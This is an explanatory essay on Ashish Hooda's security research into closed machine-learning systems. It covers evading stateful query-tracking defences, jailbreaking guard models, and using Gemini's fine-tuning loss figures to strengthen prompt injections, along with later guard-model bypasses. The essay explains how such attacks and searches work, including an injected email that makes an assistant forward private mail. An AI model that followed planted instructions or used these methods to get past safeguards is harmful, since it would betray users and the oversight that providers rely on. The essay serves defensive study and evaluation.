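# Ashish Hooda's research on what closed language models reveal through their own interfaces

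## What is the argument, and how much of it has Hooda made himself?

Ashish Hooda is a computer security researcher at Google DeepMind. Between 2023 and 2025 he co-authored three studies of machine-learning systems that outsiders can use but not inspect. In each, the researchers took the role of an attacker. Together, the studies suggest that keeping a model's internals secret protects it less than it seems to, because a public system has to respond to its users and its responses reveal information about it.

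The studies examined different systems. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) tested stateful defences, which store past queries and reject new ones that are too similar. In *PRP*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to get harmful replies past a guard model, a second model that checks requests to the main model or its replies and blocks harmful ones. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) examined Google's fine-tuning service, which let customers further train Gemini language models on their own examples.

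### The argument in three steps

The most important secret here is a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through its provider's interface, or API, which receives customers' requests and returns results. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes openness as a spectrum, on which a developer may publish the code that runs a model but withhold the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report, proposes that developers release weights only as far as demonstrated safety and the risks of the context allow. Such a rule assumes that withholding the weights provides some protection, and the argument below is about how much.

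1. A hosted model has to return something to its users, whether a reply, a score, a progress figure or a refusal.
2. What it returns depends on the model and on the defences around it, so each answer carries some information about them.
3. An automated search can gather that information over many queries and use it to build an input that makes the system misbehave.

A hosted model must answer its users, and a provider that tries to reveal less by answering less makes its service worse. Labunets and colleagues point out that developers need detailed training figures to fine-tune a model well, so a service that withheld them would be less useful. Stateful defences, which reject queries too close to earlier ones, can also block honest customers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, a 2023 workshop paper by Hooda, Mangaokar, Feng and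 colleagues, analyses how a defence that catches more attacks also raises more false alarms. An attacker can still learn from a rejection, because it shows that the query was too close to an earlier one.

Some kinds of answer carry far more information than others. An acceptance or rejection carries at most one bit, while a number reported to several decimal places can carry much more if it depends on something the attacker cares about. Almost any useful system gives answers that carry some information, so that fact alone proves little about how safe the system is.

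The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that a search can use the information at a price an attacker would pay. In such a search, which security researchers call an optimization-based attack, a program tries small changes to an input and uses the system's feedback to decide which to keep. Labunets and colleagues contrast this with linguistic attacks, in which a person or another model rephrases a request until it works. Whether the search succeeds has to be tested by experiment, because it depends on how noisy the feedback is and how many queries the provider allows.

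The attackers in these studies want a way to tell whether a change to the input has helped. They could compute this directly if they had the model's weights, but they don't, so they look for a substitute in whatever the system returns. The argument doesn't imply that attackers can recover the weights. Researchers who try to do that call it model stealing, and Labunets and colleagues treat it as a separate and harder problem.

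### What an attacker can see

Researchers classify attackers by their access in different ways. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies them by knowledge. Its white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, its black-box attacker has little or none and works through the interfaces meant for normal use, and its grey-box attacker is anywhere in between. Labunets and colleagues classify attackers by the feedback they receive. In their scheme, a white-box attacker has the weights and can calculate how each change to an input would affect the result, a grey-box attacker receives some numerical scores, and a black-box attacker sees only final outputs.

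The two schemes can give the same attack different names. Feng and colleagues call all six attacks they adapted black-box, but two of them use the probabilities that an image classifier assigns to its possible labels. Mangaokar and colleagues also use "black-box" for an attacker who can see the probabilities of a guard model's next word. Those two attacks and Mangaokar's are grey-box when sorted by feedback. Sorting by feedback is more useful here because the argument concerns what answers reveal.

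The score that matters most for language models is the loss. A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each token given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability $p$ of the whole reply. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p = -\sum_{i} \ln P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens})$$

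It falls as the model finds the reply more probable, and it reaches zero when the reply is certain.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to give a particular reply, which it currently gives once in a thousand tries. The attacker changes a word of the input and the probability doubles, from 0.001 to 0.002. This is hard to notice from outputs alone. In a thousand tries, the old input produces the reply once on average and the new input twice, but the new input will produce it zero times in about 14% of such runs, and the old one will produce it at least twice in about 26%. Telling the two apart by ordinary statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) takes about 23,500 samples of each. If the attacker can see the loss, one figure per input is enough to show the improvement, because the loss drops from 6.91 to 6.21.

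The gap widens when the reply is rarer. Doubling the probability always lowers the loss by 0.69, so a rise from one in a billion to two in a billion moves it from 20.72 to 20.03. No one could see that change by sampling. A search for a harmful input often has to begin at probabilities this low, where the wanted reply almost never appears and outputs alone don't show which changes to the input make it more likely.

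A real provider may round its figures, average them over several examples or return them in a shuffled order, so a drop of 0.69 is useful only if the noise is smaller than that or the attacker can average it away. Labunets and colleagues found that the loss reported by Gemini's fine-tuning service was noisy but still good enough to guide a search. They also note that several providers had by then stopped returning the probabilities of individual tokens in ordinary use, or returned only a short list of them, which removed a more direct source of the same information. This suggests that those providers took the risk seriously. An attacker can also work without scores. Four of the six attacks in the 2023 study need only the classifier's final label, which they compare across many slightly different images.

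### What the attackers were after

The three studies are more alike in method than in target. In the 2023 study, the protected systems are classifiers, not language models, and the attacker alters an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The 2024 study is about jailbreaks, in which the attacker is a user who wants a reply that the provider forbids.

Labunets and colleagues studied prompt injection, an attack on the user of a model. The attacker hides an instruction in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to override what the user asked for. In their example, an attacker emails someone whose assistant has access to their inbox. When the user asks for a summary of the latest message, an instruction hidden in it makes the assistant forward private mail to the attacker. They chose this problem because they consider it the most realistic security threat to systems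 built on large models. It also fits the question of closed weights well, because the attacker needs no privileged access to the victim's account and can prepare the text in advance, using an ordinary developer account with the same provider.

All three studies also assume, in some form, an adaptive attacker, who knows or infers which defence is in use and adjusts to it. NIST describes a history of researchers publishing defences and testing them against weak attacks, only for stronger attacks to break them, and says that evaluations need strong adaptive attacks. The attacker in Feng and colleagues' study does not know which stateful defence a service uses, or whether it uses one at all, and has to work this out from the responses. A defence that performs very well against an attacker who ignores it may do badly against one who adapts to it, so a success rate is hard to interpret without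 knowing which kind of attacker was tested.

### Whose argument it is

The three-step argument is a reconstruction from Hooda's papers, dissertation and slides. Some passages in them come very close to it, but the text that applies these ideas to closed weights is the Gemini study, where he is the third of five authors. He had a larger share in the earlier work. The 2023 paper lists him, Ryan Feng and Neal Mangaokar as equal contributors, and the 2024 paper does the same for him and Mangaokar.

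Hooda comes closest to a general statement of his own in the opening chapter of his University of Wisconsin–Madison dissertation, *Robustness of Multi-Component Machine Learning Systems*, which he defended on 21 April 2025 (Hooda, 2025). He complains that security research has mostly studied a model as an isolated function from inputs to outputs, whereas real products embed it in a pipeline with filters, sensors or other software. He takes from systems security the principle that a system's safety also depends on its components' "interactions and interfaces", and asks, "How do inter-component dynamics impact the security of ML-enabled systems?" The 2023 and 2024 papers are chapters 2 and 3. He presents both as ways to adapt existing optimization techniques, designed for a model on its own, to the whole system around it, an idea close to the claim about automated search.

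Hooda's dissertation, however, covers more than closed models. It includes work on cameras, voice assistants and privacy policies. In the second half, he argues that surrounding components can make up for a model's weaknesses, and describes, for instance, a voice assistant that uses a person's verified history to decide which application they meant to open. Interfaces are a source of protection in that half. In the opening chapter, he makes no claim about closed weights and mentions research on fine-tuning services only once, in a list of work he did outside the thesis.

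Hooda makes the point about leakage more plainly in his talks. In October 2023, a month before the conference that published the paper on stateful defences, he gave a talk called "Do Stateful Defenses Work Against Black-Box Attacks?" to Google's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses. More detail survives in his slides for a June 2024 talk at Visa Research, *Is Attack Detection A Viable Defense For Adversarial Machine Learning?* In them he put the 2023 and 2024 papers side by side and said the key insight of the earlier one was that stateful defences "leak information" about how they judge similarity.

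He drew a different lesson from the guard models. According to the slides, the main model's readiness to follow instructions helps the attacker there, not leakage. He concluded from both halves that developers need to test defences against stronger adaptive attacks. He also called detection a practical defence, but warned that "it is easy to overestimate" how robust it is. These conclusions are milder than the claim that closed systems reveal information about themselves, which matters for anyone citing him in support of that larger claim.

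The paper that covers closed weights is by Labunets and colleagues, who write that the usefulness of detailed training figures is "fundamentally at odds with security". It contains all three steps of the argument for one interface: developers need the figures, the figures reveal something about the underlying model, and a search can exploit what they reveal. Hooda was at Wisconsin, and the other four authors were at the University of California, San Diego. The order of names does not show how the five divided the work, but it gives no reason to call this version of the argument chiefly his.

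Hooda is also not the only one to link the two earlier papers. Mangaokar defended a dissertation built around the same two studies at the University of Michigan on 20 May 2025, a month after Hooda defended his. In *Evaluating and Designing Defenses against Input Perturbation Attacks on Black-Box Machine-Learning Models*, Mangaokar (2025) groups stateful defences and guard models as external "guard components" and finds that they too fail against an adaptive attacker. He recommends defences built for particular uses, such as detecting deepfakes. If anything, he states what the papers have in common more directly than Hooda does, though he too frames it as a failure of guards and not as a problem with secrecy.

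Hooda studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, worked for a year as a software engineer at Microsoft in India, and began a doctorate in 2019, during which he interned at Amazon and Google. He joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist in May 2025, and his homepage still listed that position in February 2026. He works on improving how well Gemini follows instructions, the same general ability that his 2024 slides identified as useful to attackers. All three studies date from his doctorate. The team that studied Gemini reported its findings to Google in November 2024, half a year before he moved there, and its paper lists gifts from Google and Amazon among its funding.

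## Do query tracking and guard models protect a closed model?

A provider that keeps its weights secret can also try to protect the model by tracking queries or running a guard model. Query tracking has failed in repeated tests on image classifiers. Guard models did badly in 2024 and have improved a lot since, although expert attackers with automated tools have beaten some of the best.

### What a rejection gives away

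Stateful defences look for the long runs of similar queries that an automated search needs. As Feng and colleagues describe them, they sit in front of a classifier, store past queries and measure how similar each new query is to the stored ones. When the similarity passes a threshold, the defence acts, usually by rejecting the query or banning the account.

Blacklight, one of the strongest query-tracking defenses in 2023, computes fingerprints from overlapping pieces of each image and rejects an image that shares too many of them with an earlier one. It stores all users' fingerprints together, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker.

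The sender knows how much each query differs from their earlier ones, so each acceptance or rejection narrows the range in which the threshold can lie. Keeping the threshold secret doesn't help much when the defence applies it to every query and shows the outcome.

### How four defences fared in 2023

Feng and colleagues tested four stateful defences. Blacklight and a similar design called PIHA protected image classifiers on three datasets: small images of objects, larger images from ImageNet, and celebrity faces. OSD, an older design that bans accounts, protected only the classifier for small images. IIoT-SDA protected a classifier that detects malware in industrial devices. The researchers ran six published attacks, first in their standard form and then in a form that adapts to the defence, with 100 test inputs for each combination and a budget of 100,000 queries. They left the defences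 running throughout.

Blacklight held every standard attack to a 0% success rate on all three collections. An older evasion technique substantially helped only one of the six attacks, which then reached at most 33%. Blacklight did far worse against the adapted attacks, the most successful of which reached 99% on the small images and 100% on the other two collections. Results varied considerably between attacks, though, and on ImageNet the weakest reached 38% and two others reached 50%.

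PIHA and IIoT-SDA each failed against an adapted attack at least 99% of the time, but they had been weaker to begin with. One standard attack already succeeded against IIoT-SDA in 91% of cases. OSD keeps a separate record for each account, so the researchers spread standard attacks over 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack, and succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

Evading the defences was also cheap. For one common attack on the small images, Blacklight raised the average number of queries from about 900 to about 1,500. Commercial services typically charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so this added less than $1. The largest increase was about $18, for an attacker who sees only labels and wants the model to give an ImageNet image one particular wrong label.

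The researchers then tried to repair Blacklight. A stricter threshold raised false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million harmless images, and all six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they changed how Blacklight computes its fingerprints, every attack succeeded at least 80% of the time. They also swapped in two well-known image-matching methods, and the attack they tried succeeded 99% of the time against one and 96% against the other. When they ran Blacklight and PIHA together, one attack still succeeded 95% of the time, and using two defences raises more false alarms than using one.

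They also considered hiding the rejection by returning a random label. An attacker could probably still detect the random answers from the distribution of responses, and an honest user who sent the same picture twice might get a wrong label.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* gives the problem a mathematical form. Let $H$ be the function that turns an image into features, and $\tau$ the distance below which the defence treats two images as too similar. An attacker takes an ordinary image $x$ and adds random noise $\delta$, with standard deviation $\beta$ in each pixel value. The detection rate is the chance that the defence flags the noisy copy. The false-positive rate is the chance that it mistakes two unrelated ordinary images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, for copies of each other:

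$$\alpha^{det} = P\big(\|H(x)-H(x+\delta)\| \le \tau\big), \qquad \alpha^{fp} = P\big(\|H(x_1)-H(x_2)\| \le \tau\big)$$

Raising $\tau$ can only push both rates up. The main theorem puts a ceiling on the detection rate for a given false-positive rate. It assumes that $H$ roughly preserves distances, multiplying the distance between any two images by at least $K_L$ and at most $K_U$. If $M$ is the average distance between two ordinary images, then

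$$\alpha^{det} \le P\left(\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha^{fp}}\right)$$

The paper expresses the right-hand side using gamma functions, which give the same probability. The ceiling is lower when the defence allows fewer false alarms or when the noise is larger.

The ceiling is loose, however, because both $K_U/K_L$ and $1/(1-\alpha^{fp})$ are at least 1. The theorem rules out very little until the noise is about as large as the average distance between two unrelated pictures, and an attacker who wants a picture to look unchanged normally uses far less noise. Experiments give better evidence for a trade-off at realistic noise levels. Hooda and his co-authors measured false alarms on up to a million images and detection on 100 images. At every noise level they tried, Blacklight and PIHA could catch more attack queries only by flagging more harmless ones.

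Those harmless images were a random sample from large collections. Some customers send long runs of nearly identical pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives security camera stills as an example of images that similarity tracking may wrongly flag. For such a customer, the false-alarm rate is probably much higher than 0.2%.

### The 2026 retest

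Developers responded to the 2023 study with new defences, and reported a 0% success rate for its adapted attacks against several of them. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) retested three of these defences in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. GWAD analyses the pattern of changes from one query to the next, QPA groups related queries into graphs, and AdvQDet measures similarity with a specially trained image encoder.

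GWAD and QPA were vulnerable when testers limited the largest change to any single pixel, a standard condition that their developers had largely left out of their tests. AdvQDet held up better. It answers a suspicious query with the label it gave to the most similar earlier one, instead of openly rejecting it. A new attack still beat it on 39% of images under its developers' limit on pixel changes, and on 75.5% under a looser limit, after 22 restarts. Its developers had not reported how often it flags harmless images, and each such mistake could give an honest user the label of someone else's picture.

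Restarts matter because no provider can store queries forever. QPA clears its records every 24 hours, so an attacker can wait and start again. Ali and colleagues want future evaluations to include restarts, false alarms, several limits on how much the attacker can change the input, and an attack designed for the defence being tested. They also found that combining stateful defences with random cropping of the input reduced attack success by up to 26.5%.

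Another approach is to make the answers less useful to attackers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a classifier defence that shapes what its scores reveal about where an attacker should search next. It lowered the success of all four attacks tested, including when attackers adapted to the defence, without reducing accuracy, and took about 15% more computing time. It addresses the leak more directly than query tracking does, but only for attacks that use scores. The 0% results that preceded the 2026 retest are a good reason to wait for a hostile evaluation before relying on it.

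### From classifiers to language models

All of these experiments used classifiers, so extending their results to language models is an inference. A defence can compare two images pixel by pixel, but prompts are harder to compare because two of them can share nearly every word and ask for different things, or ask for the same thing in different words. Honest users of language models also often send near-copies, as when a programmer resubmits a file with one line changed. Feng and colleagues note that Blacklight's developers claimed perfect detection of an attack on text, but that attack targeted a film-review classifier.

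Stateful defences for language models usually look for a harmful purpose more than for similarity between queries. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines them as systems that examine a user's past queries and responses together and block the user when the accumulated evidence points to misuse. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) applies the idea to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In that paper, the attacker splits a hacking job into harmless-looking parts and gives each to a different account, so the monitor has to connect activity across accounts. The 2023 attacks don't transfer directly to defences like these, but the leak might, because a blocked user learns that the evidence had passed some limit.

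### Guard models and secrecy

A guard model checks the content of an exchange, so it can catch a harmful request the first time someone sends it. Mangaokar and colleagues found in 2024 that guards built on several open and closed models, including GPT-3.5, added little protection even when the attacker had no access to the guard and got no feedback from it. Keeping a guard secret is therefore a weak defence. The result isn't evidence that interfaces leak information, however, because the attack worked without feedback.

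The best-documented improvement since then comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what is acceptable. For example, a user may ask about the properties of household chemicals but not about how to acquire restricted ones. A language model generated example exchanges from these rules, and the researchers then translated them, paraphrased them and applied known jailbreaking techniques. They used the resulting examples to train two guard models. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the reply as it is generated and can stop it at any point.

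The main concern was universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Someone without expertise would need many reliable answers to make a weapon, so an occasional lapse matters less. The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the service around the guard, which let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the guard had flagged a reply.

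That prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions. A more practical version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without guards. It raised the share of real traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a bug bounty eventually produced one universal jailbreak.

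### A cheaper and probably stronger successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that checking inputs and replies separately left gaps, because some exchanges look harmful only when both sides are read together. They replaced the input guard with one that reads both. It took 50% more compute to run, so they added a lighter first stage that passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that Claude already computes internally while it writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger guard.

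The table compares the four systems tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
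| One guard reading both sides | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage guard | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two-stage guard with internal probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the fall in computing overhead, which Anthropic puts at about 1% of the computing needed to run one of its larger models for the final system. The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be partly luck. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and bounties along the way.

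The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that baseline is about a third.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Getting past a guard can also make the answers worse. When the researchers applied two evasion techniques to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They found this difference worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop techniques that reduce accuracy less.

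### False alarms when the stakes are higher

A provider can choose to accept many more false alarms than a 0.05% refusal rate would produce. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company wanted to release the model for other uses while it refined the guard. In August, Anthropic retrained the guard on more detailed rules and cut these diversions by about 85%, though requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model.

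Anthropic made a similar choice for cybersecurity. It says the guard blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests to be surer of catching dangerous ones, and that this margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Developers complained about the interruptions. By September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic was promising some users roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. That figure is a reduction from an unstated starting point, so it can't be compared with the 0.05% figure. Anthropic faces the same trade-off between missing attacks and blocking honest users that the 2023 workshop paper formalised for image classifiers.

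Retraining can quickly fix a known weakness in a guard model. After a report of a technique for bypassing Fable 5's cybersecurity guard, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The service notifies users when it blocks a request, so an attacker can still see whether an attempt triggered the guard.

### Can a guard's yes-or-no answer guide a search?

Outside testers still find jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found them for every leading model it tested. The time required ranged from about 10 minutes for some kinds of harmful content to 5 hours for biological misuse. Over six months, the time required for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

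UK AISI has since produced the most direct evidence that guards on language models leak information. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an automated search that found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input guard for GPT-5, using only whether each attempt was blocked. The search took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's system, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. These costs exclude labour. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help.

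This is direct evidence that the findings on classifiers extend to language models, at least for guards that judge one exchange at a time. UK AISI doubts that better guards of this kind will be enough and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, which is a form of query tracking. Both companies have added measures against the attack. The researchers used accounts exempt from bans, and they expect that repeated flags would get an ordinary account closed.

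Attackers can open new accounts, as the 2023 tests of OSD showed. But most of the successful searches in those tests took fewer than 10,000 queries, and a search that takes several hundred thousand queries is much easier for a provider to notice.

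## What did Gemini's fine-tuning service reveal about the model behind it?

An attacker who learns only whether a guard blocked each attempt may need hundreds of thousands of queries. In 2024, Gemini's fine-tuning service gave customers more detailed information, a noisy measure of how probable any reply they submitted was under the original Gemini model. Labunets and colleagues used these measurements to strengthen prompt injections against two Gemini models. The measurements alone added about 21 percentage points to the attack's success rate.

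### Why training figures describe the original model

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads pairs of inputs and desired replies. The provider trains its model further on those pairs, using its own hardware, and lets the customer use the result but keeps the weights private. Companies use these services to make a model more accurate in their field, for example, or to get good answers from shorter prompts.

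The service reports the loss during training so that customers can tell whether it is working. If the loss stays flat, the customer may need different settings or better examples. If the loss falls on the training examples but rises on examples the customer held back, the model is probably memorising its training data.

Training software normally calculates the loss on an example before using that example to adjust the weights. The first reported loss therefore comes from the model as the provider supplied it. Later losses come from a changed model, but if training has barely changed it, they stay very close to what the original would have produced. Labunets and colleagues found that Google's service accepted jobs that barely changed the model and still reported the losses.

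The customer also chooses both the prompt and the desired reply in each training pair, which makes the loss more revealing than most other scores. At the time, Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, reported average token probabilities only for a few of the model's own most likely replies, which would not include a reply the model almost never gives. In a fine-tuning job, an attacker can enter such a reply as the desired one and receive a loss for it.

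### How good the signal was

Google did not publish how it calculated the loss, so the researchers worked it out in part by comparing the reported losses with the probabilities from Vertex AI. They assumed that both services ran the same underlying model. For an input $X$ and a reply $Y$, the figures fitted a simple relation:

$$\text{reported loss} \approx K(X) - \ln P(Y \mid X)$$

The second term is the ordinary loss. $K(X)$ is an extra amount that depends only on the input. Labunets and colleagues do not know how it arises, but they suggest that Google's figure may cover the input as well as the reply, and perhaps some hidden tokens.

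When two replies follow the same input, $K(X)$ cancels, so their losses can be compared directly. In one of the paper's examples, the input is an instruction to repeat "quick brown fox". The service reported a loss of 16.1 for the correct reply and 41.7 for the same reply with "Ham" as its first word. If the relation holds, the second reply was more than a hundred billion times less probable under the model.

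The comparison is harder for an attacker, who keeps the wanted reply fixed and changes the input, because $K(X)$ changes with the input. Suppose a new input doubles the probability of the wanted reply, which lowers the second term by 0.69. If $K(X)$ also rises by 1, the reported loss rises by 0.31, and the attacker wrongly rejects the new input.

The researchers ran three checks on how much this matters. First, they gradually lengthened the replies to three prompts, including a request for an essay on the benefits of exercise. The reported loss and the reply's total negative log-probability rose together, and the difference between them stayed nearly constant for each prompt. Next, they compared the two figures across ten open-ended questions. The match became almost perfect for long replies, where the log-probabilities are large and differences in $K(X)$ have little effect.

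However, many injections aim for a short reply, so the third check used questions with brief, well-known answers, such as the breed of Scooby-Doo. In each round, the researchers made ten versions of a question by adding a random token to it, picked the version with the lowest reported loss, and checked where it ranked by true probability. They repeated this 100 times for each of three questions. The version they picked was not always the best, but it was usually among the top few, which is accurate enough for a search that makes many small choices.

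All three checks used replies that Gemini was already giving, because Vertex AI reported probabilities only for those. The reply an attacker wants is often improbable at first, so the attack itself is the best evidence that the signal is useful in such cases.

### How much the loss helped an attacker

Labunets and colleagues sampled 40 indirect prompt injections as test cases from PurpleLlama, a set of security benchmarks published by Meta. The injections were originally written by hand by security researchers and are hidden in web pages, code and other documents. Some are meant to make the model give a wrong answer, and others to direct the user to a phishing site. The researchers left out injections written in unusual encodings because Gemini did not follow them.

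GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each attack had worked. The benchmark's own judging questions were too lenient. In one case, a comment in some code told the model to report that the output was 10, and the attack counted as a success if the reply contained "10". Gemini sometimes gave a reply that contained "10" but warned the user that a comment in the code was trying to override the calculation. The researchers rewrote the questions so that an attack counted only if the model gave the false answer with no hint that anything was wrong. The old questions had also missed some real successes, such as a reply with "one hundred" written in words.

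The researchers tested each injection in three forms: as written, with text added by a search guided by the loss, and with text added by the same search given random numbers instead of losses.

| Model | Unmodified | Random numbers | Real losses | Gain from the loss itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% | 21.5 points |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% | 20.7 points |

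The last column is the best measure of the leak, because the two searches were otherwise identical. The gain it shows is eight or nine of the 40 injections. The standard deviations across repeated scoring were about 4 points, far less than the gain, but they don't reflect the uncertainty from using only 40 injections from one benchmark.

Random changes worked surprisingly well, adding 16.3 points on 1.5 Flash and 18.8 on 1.0 Pro. Part of this gain may be luck, because the researchers counted the best-scoring version the search found for each injection, while an unmodified injection had only one version to score. Both searches had this advantage, so it does not explain the difference between them.

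Press coverage overstated how much the leak helped attackers. Android Authority's *Gemini hackers are using its own tools against it* (2025) reported success rates "more than double" the baseline, which is true of 1.5 Flash, where the ratio was 2.4, but not of 1.0 Pro, where it was 1.9. More importantly, an attacker could have achieved nearly half of the improvement without seeing any loss values.

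Success also depended on what the injection was meant to do. Attempts to send users to a fake password-reset page worked only about 10% of the time on 1.5 Flash and 20% on 1.0 Pro. The researchers attributed these low rates to safety training. Attempts to mislead the model about a piece of code worked 40% of the time on 1.5 Flash and 80% on 1.0 Pro. Injections in every other category worked more than 60% of the time on both models.

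The attack was slow but cost little. Google charged nothing for fine-tuning in November 2024, and the researchers spent less than $10 in total collecting replies from Gemini. One injection took 90 fine-tuning requests, or about 15 hours on 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. An attacker preparing a single malicious email could easily wait that long.

### What happened on other Gemini models

The researchers then tested the finished injections on other models. Between versions of Gemini 1.0 Pro, injections built with real losses still beat those built with random numbers by 21 to 26.5 points. On a different Gemini model, the lead shrank to 0 to 11 points. This suggests that much of the information in the loss was specific to the model that produced it.

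Injections built against Gemini 1.5 Flash with real losses succeeded 89.0% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest model in the test. Those built with random numbers succeeded 85.5% of the time, and unmodified injections succeeded 48.0% of the time. Random changes already worked so well that the real losses could add little, so an attacker hardly needed the leaked losses to mislead the newer model.

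Labunets and colleagues suspect that 2.0 Flash was better at following instructions, including those an attacker had planted. Consistent with this, Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that more capable models are not always more secure.

### Why Google's own test gave a much lower figure

Google had already tested Gemini 1.5 against automated prompt injection. According to Labunets and colleagues, Google used 15 million queries and internal access to the model, and its injections made the model disclose sensitive information between 0% and 9% of the time. Labunets and colleagues present their own figure of 65.3% as evidence that the risk is greater than Google's results suggested. But the two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the fine-tuning service helped the attack.

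Google was looking for universal injections, single texts that work in many situations. Labunets and colleagues built a separate injection for each of their 40 cases, and they acknowledge that an injection built for one case might not work in another. Their search also used the exact system instructions and user question from each case. A real attacker would often have to guess these, and the researchers did not test how well an injection works when the guess is wrong.

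The attacks also had different goals. In the PurpleLlama test, it could be enough to make the model misreport what a few lines of code print. In January 2025, Google described its newer tests in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. These stage an email attack much like the one in Labunets and colleagues' example, except that the user has already told the assistant private details, such as a passport number. The attacker has not seen the conversation, so the same email has to extract whatever private information each conversation contains. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a later generation of models, measures success as the percentage of that information that reaches the attacker.

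The choice of test can change which model looks safer. The Gemini 2.0 models were becoming more resistant to some kinds of injection by Google's measure, but 2.0 Flash was among the easiest to attack in the tests by Labunets and colleagues.

The 15 million queries cannot be compared directly with the 90 requests, because each fine-tuning request scored a large batch of candidate inputs. Building one injection meant evaluating tens of thousands of candidates. That is still far fewer than 15 million, but Google was attempting a harder task.

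Google's newer tests support the idea that scores help attackers. Two of the three automated attacks Google describes rely on the target model's estimate of how likely the attack is to succeed. Google could read these estimates internally, and Labunets and colleagues argue that an outsider could have used the fine-tuning loss instead.

### Google's fix and what it cost

Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google on 18 November 2024. When the press covered it in late March 2025, Google did not address the technique directly. In a general statement quoted by Android Authority, Google called defending against such attacks "an ongoing priority" and mentioned existing safeguards.

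In early April, Google restricted two of the settings customers could choose for training jobs. One restriction ruled out jobs that leave the model almost unchanged, so that reported losses would reflect the original model less closely. The other made each reported loss cover several examples together. Google told the researchers that attackers "can no longer correlate the reported loss values to the individual inputs". There is good reason to expect the fix to work, but the paper reports no attempt to repeat the attack under the new limits.

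The researchers doubt that restrictions like these are a good general answer. They argue that developers choose training settings to suit their data, and that gentle training is often more stable, so a provider that removes those choices makes its service worse for honest customers. They add that fine-tuning is expensive to offer, so losing customers over such limits could undermine the business. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes the same view and calls the conflict a "structural dilemma".

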